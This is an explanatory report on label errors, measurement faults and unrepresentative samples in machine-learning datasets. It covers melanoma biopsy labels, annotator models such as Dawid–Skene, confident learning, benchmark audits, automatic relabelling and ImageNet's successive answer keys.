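# Correcting labels, measurements and samples in machine-learning data: what it achieves and where it stops

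## What are label bias, measurement error and unrepresentative data?

Label bias, measurement error and unrepresentative data are faults in the data used to train and test machine-learning models. A label may be wrong, a measurement may be inaccurate, or the people and situations in a dataset may differ from those the model will be used on. These faults matter most in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples that already include an answer.

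Each example in supervised learning pairs an input, such as a photograph or a set of test results, with a label, the answer somebody recorded for that input. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the example of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog". Sorting inputs into categories like these is called classification. When the label is a number, such as a temperature, the task is called regression. During training, the learning algorithm searches a large family of possible rules for turning inputs into labels, looking for one whose outputs differ as little as possible from the labels in the training set.

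A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back as a test set. A benchmark is a test set that many research groups share, together with a rule for scoring. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's prediction matches the label. Because accuracy compares predictions only with labels, a model that correctly answers "dog" is marked wrong if the photograph is labelled "cat".

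### From a skin lesion to a label

Suppose a dermatologist finds a dark spot on a patient's back and cannot rule out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A surgeon removes the spot, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and decides whether it is a melanoma or a harmless mole. Somebody enters the diagnosis in a database next to a photograph of the spot. Later a team trains a model to predict the recorded diagnosis from such photographs.

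In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher of science Eran Tal (2023) describes this as a chain of operationalisations, a series of observable stand-ins for something that people cannot observe directly. The chain has four levels, and a different error enters at each link between them. The lowest level is the event itself, here the tissue and the examination of it. The second is the recorded label, the entry in the database. The third is the intended label, which the example would carry if nobody had made an error in collecting or recording the data. The highest is the target variable, or target, which is what the people using the model want to know, as they would define it.

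A data acquisition error is a fault in measuring or recording an event. For example, a clerk types "negative" for a positive result, an entry goes missing, or one lesion appears in the database as two. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, looked for such errors in HAM10000, a popular collection of skin photographs from Australia and Austria. Its 10,015 images show 7,470 lesions, because many lesions were photographed more than once. Each lesion is meant to have one identifier, so that users can recognise the repeats. The researchers used software to pick out the 1,000 most similar pairs of images, then inspected by eye the pairs whose identifiers differed. They found 18 pairs in which both images showed the same lesion.

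A correctly typed entry can still contain a wrong diagnosis. Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the intended one. Biopsy is the usual gold standard for diagnosing skin cancer, and Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) examined its reliability in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*. They collected 792 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals and had eight outside experts examine every slide independently. The panel disagreed with the local pathologist in 118 cases, or 14.9%. It moved 53 lesions out of the invasive melanoma category and only 13 into it from the mole and non-invasive melanoma categories, which suggests that local pathologists systematically overdiagnosed invasive melanoma.

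However, the 14.9% figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of biopsy labels. All eight experts agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions. For 72 lesions, fewer than five agreed on any one label, so the most experienced member chose it. The panel also worked without the special tissue stains that pathologists can order in normal practice. The intended label is clear in concept, but for some lesions eight specialists cannot determine it.

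The last link is between the intended label and the target variable. Tal calls a difference between the two target specification bias. It can arise even when every diagnosis is right, because a diagnosis records what happened under the care a patient received, while a doctor may want to know what equally prompt and reliable testing would have found. The idea is broader than the problem of proxy labels, which are labels of a different kind from the target, such as the cost of a patient's care used to represent the severity of the illness.

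The chain's categories can overlap in practice. A mistyped diagnosis, for example, starts as a data acquisition error but also leaves a recorded label that differs from the intended one. The chain is still useful for identifying where a fault arose and therefore who could repair it, whether the clerk, the pathologist, or the people who decided what the model should predict.

A dataset can also be unrepresentative because of which patients it includes, even if every entry is correct. In the German collection, about 86% of patients had skin of type II or III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Only one of the 792 lesions came from a patient with type VI. Public datasets are similarly skewed. In *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) found 35 such datasets in the reviews they surveyed.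 More than 70% of the contributors were in North America, Europe or Oceania. Only three datasets explicitly included skin tone, so users of the others cannot readily check who is missing.

### The same words in different hands

Tal counts an unrepresentative sample as one source of label bias, because intended labels belong to an ideal dataset, which would represent the intended population. Many authors treat unrepresentative samples and label bias as separate problems. In their experiments, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, create underrepresentation by deleting members of a disadvantaged group from the training set, and label bias by changing some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Survey statisticians make a similar distinction in their "total survey error" framework, which separates measurement errors from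 representation errors. Skipped questions are mostly a measurement problem, while non-participation is usually a representation problem. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, recommend this framework to machine-learning researchers.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) uses "label bias" more narrowly, only for cases where the probability that the recorded label matches the right one differs between groups, such as women and men. If 10% of labels were wrong in each group, and all in the same direction, there would be no label bias under this definition but a good deal under Tal's. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) falls somewhere in between. It contrasts label noise, meaning generic disagreement between observed and intended labels,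 with systematic error tied to a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol.

"Measurement error" is also used inconsistently. Tal applies it to the lowest link of the chain. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), "measurement bias" concerns only the inputs. Its example is a lender that treats days worked in the past three years as a sign of job stability, which disadvantages women who took maternity leave. Even *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019), which Tal cites on label bias, treats all the training data, both inputs and labels, as biased and corrects it by giving some examples more weight than others.

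Readers therefore have to check how each of these works defines its terms. In this report, label bias means any systematic difference between the recorded label and the intended one, whether or not it varies between groups. Label noise is broader and covers all wrong labels, random or systematic. We use "data acquisition error" instead of "measurement error", and it covers inputs as well as labels. We keep "unrepresentative sample" as a separate term because relabelling can't add the missing patients.

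### Random, class-dependent and example-dependent noise

Which examples are mislabeled greatly affects how much harm the errors do and whether anyone can correct for them. Researchers describe the pattern of errors by what the probability of an error depends on.

Random noise affects every entry with the same probability. For example, a clerk who mistypes one entry in fifty, regardless of the lesion or diagnosis, produces random noise at a rate of 2%.

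With class-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the true class. For example, a pathologist might miss 10% of melanomas but mistake only 3% of moles for melanoma. Those two numbers describe the noise completely. With more than two classes, describing the noise takes a table in which each row gives the probability of each label for one true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines class-dependent noise by such a table and notes that this definition treats all examples of a class alike.

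Example-dependent noise does not have that restriction, so two melanomas may have quite different chances of being mislabeled. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which a reader is more likely to mislabel than a sharp one.

The German biopsies show signs of both kinds of dependence. Agreement varied by class, with all eight experts agreeing on 64% of the moles but only 14% of the non-invasive melanomas. Among invasive melanomas, it also varied with the thickness of the individual tumour. The experts reached no majority on 33% of those up to one millimetre thick, compared with fewer than 3.5% in each thicker category. A single pathologist's label is more likely to be wrong where the experts disagreed, although disagreement is not the same as error.

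Theorists usually also assume that the two error rates in a two-class problem sum to less than one. Otherwise the labels are either uninformative about the truth or negatively correlated with it. The condition is equivalent to requiring a positive Youden's index (J), which is a labeller's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. J is zero for someone who labels lesions by tossing a coin, and 0.87 for the imaginary pathologist, who catches 90% of melanomas and mistakes 3% of moles for melanomas.

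Names for the noise types vary too. Some researchers borrow terms from work on missing data and call label noise "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random". These terms are less clear than plainer names such as "example-dependent", because researchers define them differently. Diochnos classes example-dependent noise as "at random" and keeps "not at random" for labels that an adversary may have chosen, whereas Frénay and Verleysen, in an earlier taxonomy, class noise that depends on an example's features as "not at random".

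### Faults in training data and faults in test data

A wrong label changes the model if it is in the training set, but only the model's score if it is in the test set.

Gruber and colleagues work out the training side for a yes-or-no label. For inputs of a given appearance x,

P(recorded yes | x) = P(true yes | x) + P(false yes | x) − P(false no | x).

A model trained on the records learns the left-hand side, though its users want the first term on the right. Suppose 10% of lesions with a certain look are melanomas, and 5% of labels flip at random in either direction. Then 9.5% of the lesions will be correctly labelled as melanoma and 4.5% falsely, for a total of 14%. A model that fits those records perfectly will give a risk of 14% where the true risk is 10%, so label errors can bias predictions even when they are equally likely in both directions. Collecting more labels of the same quality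 does not help, because the model will only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. The two error terms cancel only if false positives and false negatives are equally common for every kind of input. With equal flip rates, that would require exactly half the lesions of each kind to be melanomas.

For test data, Diochnos distinguishes a model's risk, which is how often it is wrong about the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from the recorded labels. Those labels may be faulty, and someone who has only the labels can measure only the disagreement rate. If random noise flips 5% of the labels in a two-class test set, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is truly right 80% of the time scores 77%, because it agrees with the label on 76% of examples where both are right and on another 1% where both are wrong. The better model still scores higher on average under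 random noise, but by 18 points instead of 20. If the noise depends on the class or the example, the better model may not score higher.

A test set can mislead even if every label is correct. The makers of DermaMNIST, a benchmark of shrunken HAM10000 images, split the images into training and test sets without keeping pictures of the same lesion together. Abhishek and colleagues counted an overlap of 886 images, showing 641 lesions. A model can score well on those images by recognising a lesion it has already seen, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it would do with a new patient.

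Experimenters isolate the effect of training faults by corrupting the training data and leaving the test set unchanged. Ceccon and colleagues do this, and in the extreme case they remove every member of the disadvantaged group from the training set but keep the group in the test set. However, their test sets are unbiased only in the sense that nobody added faults to them. One comes from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and Li and colleagues cite work that warns of label bias when rearrest is used to measure reoffending.

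Outside such experiments, developers commonly split one dataset into a training set and a test set, so both have the same faults. If the pathologists who labeled the data tend to diagnose melanoma too often, the model learns to do the same and scores higher on the test than a model that didn't would.

### Relabelling, better measurement and wider sampling

People address wrong labels by relabeling, which means giving existing examples new labels through a more careful procedure, such as using a panel of eight pathologists instead of one. They address data acquisition error by measuring and recording better. They address an unrepresentative sample by diversifying it, which means collecting examples from the people and places that the dataset lacks.

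Diagnosing more carefully in the first place may reduce the need for relabelling. Haggenmüller and colleagues compared how often local diagnoses differed from the panel's at six of the eight German hospitals (the other two had too few cases). The rate was 5.7% at one hospital and between 17.5% and 19.3% at the other five. The hospital with the lowest rate required a second pathologist to confirm any melanoma, routinely used extra stains, and often examined doubtful lesions with a special microscope before surgery. It is unclear which of these practices lowered the rate, or whether the hospital's patients were simply easier to diagnose.

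Tal calls such efforts laudable and identifies an assumption they share, that accurate labels on a representative sample define success. On this view, which Tal calls the label-matching conception of accuracy, a model is perfectly accurate if and only if it reproduces every label in such a dataset. The view is appealing because, once the labels are good enough, someone who knows nothing about skin cancer can score a model that detects it by counting matches.

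## How are wrong labels found and corrected?

The simplest way to check a label is to have more people label the same example. The eight pathologists who re-examined the German biopsies decided most labels by majority vote, and a project with less money might use three annotators (people who supply labels). Suppose there are two possible labels, each annotator is right on 90% of examples, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong only when at least two annotators mislabel the same example, which happens 2.8% of the time.

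### Weighing annotators by their error rates

A majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that instead weights annotators by their estimated reliability. As Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, the model estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, so it doesn't need any labels already known to be correct.

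The computer starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for every example. It compares each annotator's labels with those answers to estimate how often that person gives each label to examples of each class. It then uses these error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every example, which gives reliable annotators more weight. It re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

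This procedure can overrule a majority. Suppose pathologists A, B and C examine the same large set of slides, half of which show melanomas. A is right 95% of the time and B and C only 60% of the time, on both kinds of slide, and they err independently. B and C outvote A on 17% of the slides. In the first round, A matches the majority on 83% of slides and B and C each match it on 76%, so A looks only slightly better. But when the computer applies those rates to the slides where A was outvoted, it gives A's diagnosis a 33% chance of being right. These slides then count partly in A's favour when the computer re-estimates the error rates. The chance passes 50% by the fifth round and eventually settles at 89%.

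The evidence against B and C is how often the three agree. A agrees with each of them on 59% of slides, while B and C agree with each other on 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The result also depends on how common each class is. If only 10% of the slides showed melanomas and A alone diagnosed one, the probability of melanoma would be 48% and the label would stay "mole". One later model, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each example is.

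### Confident learning

Many datasets have only one label per example, and collecting two more for each of a million pictures is expensive. Confident learning uses a trained model as the second opinion. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the data into parts (they used four). Train a model on all parts but one, have it give a probability for every class to each example in the remaining part, and repeat until every example has its probabilities. No example's probabilities then come from a model that could have memorised its label.
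2. Set a threshold for each class. For "dog", this is the average probability of "dog" among the examples labelled "dog".
3. For each example, look for classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there is one, count it as the likely true label. If there are several, take the most probable, and if there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Enter the counts in a matrix, with recorded labels as rows and likely true labels as columns. Examples off the diagonal are suspects.
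5. Rank the suspects by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label, lowest first.

Take eight pictures, four labelled "dog" and four labelled "cat".

| Picture | Recorded label | Probability of dog | Probability of cat | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | cat (suspect) |
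| 5 | cat | 0.1 | 0.9 | cat |
| 6 | cat | 0.4 | 0.6 | cat |
| 7 | cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | not counted |
| 8 | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog (suspect) |

The threshold is 0.7 for dogs and 0.5 for cats. The "dog" row of the matrix therefore has three likely dogs and one likely cat, and the "cat" row has two likely cats and one likely dog. Because picture 7 dropped out, the computer scales the "cat" row up from three pictures to four. The estimated share of wrong labels is then (1 + 1.33) / 8, or 29%. Picture 8 is first on the list of suspected errors, with a difference of −0.8, followed by picture 4 with −0.6.

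Picture 7 shows why the thresholds matter. This model gives high probabilities to dogs in general, so 0.6 is weak evidence of a dog. A cruder rule that took the more probable class as the truth would still call the picture a mislabelled dog.

Northcutt and colleagues then remove the suspect examples and give more weight to the remaining examples of the affected classes. Human checkers could review the same list instead. The matrix also shows which classes people confuse. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". They also found two classes for the same garment, the maillot, which is a fault in the list of labels rather than in any one picture.

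The researchers proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-dependent, each label is more likely to go to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class, and the model's probabilities are close enough to their ideal values. In the experiments where they knew the correct labels, they added the errors themselves and made them class-dependent too. Those experiments are weaker evidence of how well the method works on datasets like the German biopsies, where difficulty also varied within a class.

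### Spending a limited relabelling budget

A ranked list can save experts' time, but the most suspicious examples are not always the cheapest to fix. Experts may need several opinions to settle an ambiguous X-ray. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, therefore rank examples by a score that allows for ambiguity. For an example with one recorded label,

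score = −log p(recorded label) − H,

where p is the model's probability and H is the entropy of all its probabilities for that example. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. With two classes and natural logarithms, an example whose recorded label has a probability of 5% scores 2.8. One at 50% scores 0, and one at 95% scores about −0.15. Clear errors thus come first, ambiguous examples next, and labels that the model confidently supports last.

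Each selected image goes to one annotator after another until one label has more votes than any other. The original label counts as a vote, so it takes at least two annotators to overturn it but only one to confirm it, even if that annotator is repeating the original mistake.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested this in simulations. One used CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and another used 26,600 chest X-rays with several labels each. The simulations drew each new annotation at random, in proportion to how often human annotators had chosen that label for the image. At the start, 15% of the photographs and 12.7% of the X-rays had wrong labels. Picking images at random took 2.5 times as many new annotations as the ranking did to reach 90% correct labels for the photographs, and three times as many for the X-rays. The largest reported saving was fourfold.

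Cleaning also improved a model trained on the data. With 30% of labels wrong in 5,000 training photographs, a standard image classifier was right on 64.1% of a clean test set. After annotators (again simulated) relabelled about a third of the photographs, this rose to 68.4%. It rose to 70.9% when the model that ranked the photographs had first learned from images without labels, which gives it less chance to memorise wrong ones. Perfect labels would have given 73.6%. The choice of ranking model mattered a good deal, and the better one recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

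### Audits that use many models' answers

Dozens of language models, the programs that generate text, have already answered the same benchmark questions, and the pattern of their answers can also reveal errors in the answer key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and describes each question by a curve:

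P(model's answer matches the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. Stronger models match the key more often on a sound question, but less often if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fit each question's curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then rank questions by how much better the second curve fits. One error they found was in a question on Japanese business etiquette, where the supposedly better answer states that women are expected to lead meetings.

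They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874 questions. Of the top 200, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside questions with more than one acceptable answer. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%. Counting all the models equally gave 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from relying on the strong models.

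A language model, GPT-5.4, judged these questions by weighing the arguments that strong models gave for and against each key, and nobody checked all the questions by hand. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 models barely changed the ranking, but the judge and the panel may still make the same mistakes. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be right because experts had written and checked them. On these six, weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Response patterns cannot distinguish such questions from ones with wrong keys, and Land and Bikel recommend the ranking only as a queue for review.

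The wrong keys also revealed an outlier among reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Most agreed with the flagged keys on 38% of questions, but one agreed on 78%. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses correlations between questions. If a model's total score sums up its ability, models that answer one question correctly should also tend to answer the others correctly. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the others may therefore be faulty. The researchers flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks and had people review them, including two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker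 for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

Many of those faults were not wrong labels in the usual sense. For one arithmetic question, the scoring program accepted the correct answer "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In the Thai exam, software that read scanned pages had apparently mistaken the numeral seven for a three, which removed the correct option. A subject expert who saw only the answer key could easily miss this data acquisition error.

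The correlation test can wrongly flag a good question that needs an unusual skill. Such a question can correlate negatively with the rest of the benchmark because the models that have the skill may be poor at everything else. Truong and colleagues also found that detection improved with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

A third kind of audit examines the benchmark itself. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) present Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses an agent (a language model that can open files and run commands) to inspect a task's instructions, software environment and scoring code. The agent cites the files behind each fault it reports. This suits programming benchmarks, where the "label" may be a set of automated tests. In a typical fault,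 the instructions call for sorted records without specifying an order, but the test accepts only one order.

Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, the agent reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of tasks. This figure includes unconfirmed reports. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including partial matches. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, one of the benchmarks, had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults, and the agent found 14 of these, or 17 including partial matches. Those fixes are perhaps the best evidence in the study, since the maintainers had no reason to favour the agent.

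### Letting software replace the labels

All the audits above end with a list for someone to check. Automatic relabelling skips that step and writes new labels into the dataset. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, present one such method, Canola. It first picks out examples whose labels are probably right, because models trained on the data predict the same ones. From these it estimates a table of how often each true class receives each recorded label. It then trains a model to predict the true label, using the table to convert each prediction into the label that an annotator would probably have recorded, and scores the model on that. Only when training has settled down does Canola adjust the labels, and it does so gradually:

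new label = α × model's prediction + (1 − α) × old label,

where each label is a set of class probabilities and α lies between 0 and 1. The whole process repeats several times, and the most probable class becomes the final label.

In tests on six datasets, Canola removed about a quarter of the errors on average. The table below compares it with three earlier methods. Docta compares each example's label with those of similar examples and replaces it if they disagree (the table shows figures for its majority-vote version). SELC uses a model's predictions from early in training, before the model has memorised wrong labels. SiDyP takes candidate labels from similar examples and refines them with a second model.

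| Data and source of labels | Wrong at first | Docta | SELC | SiDyP | Canola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, language model | 19.0% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 29.9% | 16.3% |
| Yahoo questions, language model | 40.0% | 48.4% | 40.4% | 41.2% | 35.9% |
| News articles, automatic rules | 44.1% | 33.6% | 34.5% | 29.8% | 16.4% |
| Clothing photographs, real-world errors | 38.3% | 35.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 28.5% |

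In the first two rows, some of the corrected datasets are worse than the originals. SiDyP increased the errors in the news articles by more than half. For example, a language model had correctly labelled one satellite picture "meadow", but it looked like a forest, and all three rival methods changed the label to "forest". Canola also marked the picture as suspicious at first, but kept the right label.

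Many of the same researchers developed a second method, Relabeler, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*. It treats the recorded label as evidence even when it looks wrong. For each suspicious example it chooses the class y with the highest value of

P(y | picture) × P(recorded label | picture, y).

Suppose a model gives a picture a 60% chance of being a forest and a 40% chance of being a meadow, and the recorded label is "meadow". If annotators label such forests "meadow" 5% of the time and such meadows "meadow" 90% of the time, multiplying each class's probability by the matching annotator rate gives 0.03 for forest and 0.36 for meadow, so the label stays. A method that used only the model's prediction would have changed it to "forest".

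Relabeler worked very well on some data but barely changed the share of wrong labels in other data. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the share from 40% to 7.5%. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the share went from 20% to 20.3%. In samples of computer code, Relabeler lowered the share from 20% to 19.9%, while Docta more than doubled it, to 42.6%.

The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct labels. Someone correcting a real dataset usually doesn't have them, and the corrected version may look cleaner only because its labels now agree with a model. Having people carefully relabel a small random sample would show whether the error rate had gone up or down.

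Results on one kind of noise may also not carry over to another. Islam and colleagues degraded pictures and records in controlled ways, such as with blur or missing values, and had a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways that did not appear when fallible labellers made errors at a similar rate on undamaged inputs.

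### Hard cases, shared mistakes and honest disagreement

A detector that compares labels with a model's predictions finds labels that are unusual, given the rest of the data. Wrong labels are often unusual, but so are correct labels on rare cases. In a set of 1,000 photographs labelled "melanoma", ten might really show moles and another 20 might show a pale form of melanoma that is rare in the training data. The detector may rank all 30 as its top suspects. A dermatologist who checks them will remove ten labels and keep 20, but software that deletes every suspect will also remove the only pictures from which the model could have learned to recognise pale melanomas.

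The opposite failure is harder to notice. If most annotators make the same mistake on a certain kind of example, the model learns the mistake and its predictions agree with the wrong labels. Suppose the pathologists in a region label 70% of a certain type of harmless mole as melanoma. A model trained on their labels will predict melanoma for that type, so the 30% that are labelled correctly will be flagged as suspected errors. Confident learning's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and here it also depends on the type of mole.

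More votes do not solve the problem. If pathologists B and C trained together and make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every slide, even though each is still right on only 60% of them. The Dawid–Skene model fits this pattern perfectly by treating B and C as always right and estimating A's accuracy at 59%, when it is actually 95%. Language models that learned from much the same text could mislead an audit in a similar way. Land and Bikel removed models whose answers were nearly duplicates, but they acknowledge that the remaining 114 are not fully independent.

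Chew and colleagues offer a way to separate these problems. They adapt a model that survey researchers use for errors in people's answers. If annotator i labels example j on occasion t, then

recorded label = true label + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

The term β is error from the example itself, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous sentence. The term ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, perhaps from a lack of medical knowledge, and σ is a passing slip from tiredness or distraction. If the same person labels the same example twice and gives different answers, the difference must come from σ. The equation helps explain what averaging over many annotators can do, although category labels do not literally add up like this. Slips tend to cancel out, and so do personal tendencies if they point in different directions. The β term is the same for everyone who sees the example, so it remains however many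 people vote. Removing it requires better evidence, such as a sharper image or the special tissue stains that the German panel lacked.

Majority voting does not distinguish between the three terms, even though each has a different remedy. A project might respond to a large ρ with training or more expert annotators, and to a large σ with shorter sessions.

The equation assumes that each example has one true label. This is reasonable for a biopsy, even if eight specialists cannot agree on it, but less reasonable for whether a comment counts as hate speech. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model to let the true label differ between annotators, so an annotator is wrong only if the recorded label departs from their own considered judgement. They applied the framework to a dataset in which several people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They found evidence of all three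 kinds of error and of a fourth component, which captures how a particular annotator relates to a particular example. They also provide a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones.

Whether correction makes sense depends on whether there is one shared truth or the truth varies by person. If the truth is shared, a lone dissenting label is probably a mistake, and developers have good reason to question it using a vote or a detector. If it varies by person, the same label may accurately record a minority view, and replacing it would add an error. Developers can then keep every annotator's label and train a model to predict how opinions divide or what a particular person would say.

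## What happens to benchmark scores when test labels are corrected?

Most benchmarks have an answer key with one right answer per question. When an entry in the key is wrong, the benchmark marks the correct answer as wrong and gives a point to any model that makes the same mistake as the key. The effect on scores therefore depends on how many entries are wrong and on whether models tend to repeat the key's mistakes.

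Suppose a test offers two answers per question, a share r of the key is wrong, and a model of true accuracy a makes its errors independently of the key's. Its expected score is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, a model's true accuracy is a, and a fraction r of the answer key is wrong. If the model's errors and the key's errors are independent, the model's expected score is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r. The first term covers questions that the model and the key both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong. With a at 95% and r at 10%, the model scores 86%. Independent errors narrow the gaps between models without changing their expected order, so correcting the key should widen the gaps again. If the test offers a thousand answers, two wrong answers rarely coincide, and the score is close to a(1 − r).

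When a model makes the same mistakes as the answer key, it can outscore a more accurate model. Suppose 10% of the answers in a two-choice test's key are wrong. Model A answers 94% of the correctly labeled questions correctly but repeats the key's mistake on 40% of the mislabeled ones, while model B answers 95% of each group correctly. A scores 88.6% and B scores 86%, although their true accuracies are 90.6% and 95%.

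### ImageNet's successive answer keys

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set, are probably the best-studied case. The dataset's makers searched the internet for pictures of each of 1,000 classes and then asked annotators whether the class was present. The annotators did not compare that class with the other 999. A picture of a desk might therefore carry the label "monitor", "computer keyboard" or "desk", depending on which search had found it.

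In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) created a new set of labels called ReaL. They collected candidate labels from six models and kept the original label unchecked where all the models agreed with it. For the remaining images, five people accepted or rejected each candidate, and the researchers combined their answers with the Dawid–Skene model. An image could have several correct labels, and a model's prediction counted as correct if it matched any of them. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 extra points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

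Part of the recent progress came from models learning patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. A picture labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. VGG16, a much older model, matched it 60% of the time, so it had learned these patterns too.

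In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest sets. They confirmed about half of the errors, which puts the average error rate at 3.3% or more, since nobody checked the examples that the software hadn't flagged. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles.

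Correcting the test labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of models, because too few images were mislabelled to affect it. On the mislabelled images alone, larger models predicted the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet's corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images increased by 6%.

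The most thorough attempt so far is ReImageNet, for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. Their trained team of seven included dog enthusiasts and car buffs. Each annotator took a group of related classes, studied the pictures, and wrote a working definition for every class. The annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it, with suggestions from one model that locates objects and another that ranks likely classes. The team traced one photograph of a supposed Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the animal was a sidewinder, a near-identical American snake.

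The annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines didn't cover, so the team had to revise guidelines it had expected to write only once. At first, annotators were told to label every visible object, and they labelled even socks a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only from context. The number of labels on a picture then depended on how hard the annotator looked, so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. Annotators also repeatedly had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so the team added tags for toys, drawings and reflections. A second pass over the images is still under way.

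Judged against the new labels, about 12% of the original ones are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The share of images with several valid labels is 33.3%, compared with 14.9% in ReaL, partly because of the early instruction to label everything.

The table shows what this did to the scores of six models. It leaves out the images with no valid label.

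| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | language model that accepts images | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | language model that accepts images | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| SigLIP2-g | model that matches images to text | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
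| EVA-02 | classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4's gain reflects both the correction of wrong labels and a more lenient scoring rule. The new scoring accepts any of several answers where the old scoring accepted only one, which raises scores even on images whose original label was correct. For example, if a photograph of a barber's shop also shows a television, "television" used to count as an error and now counts as correct.

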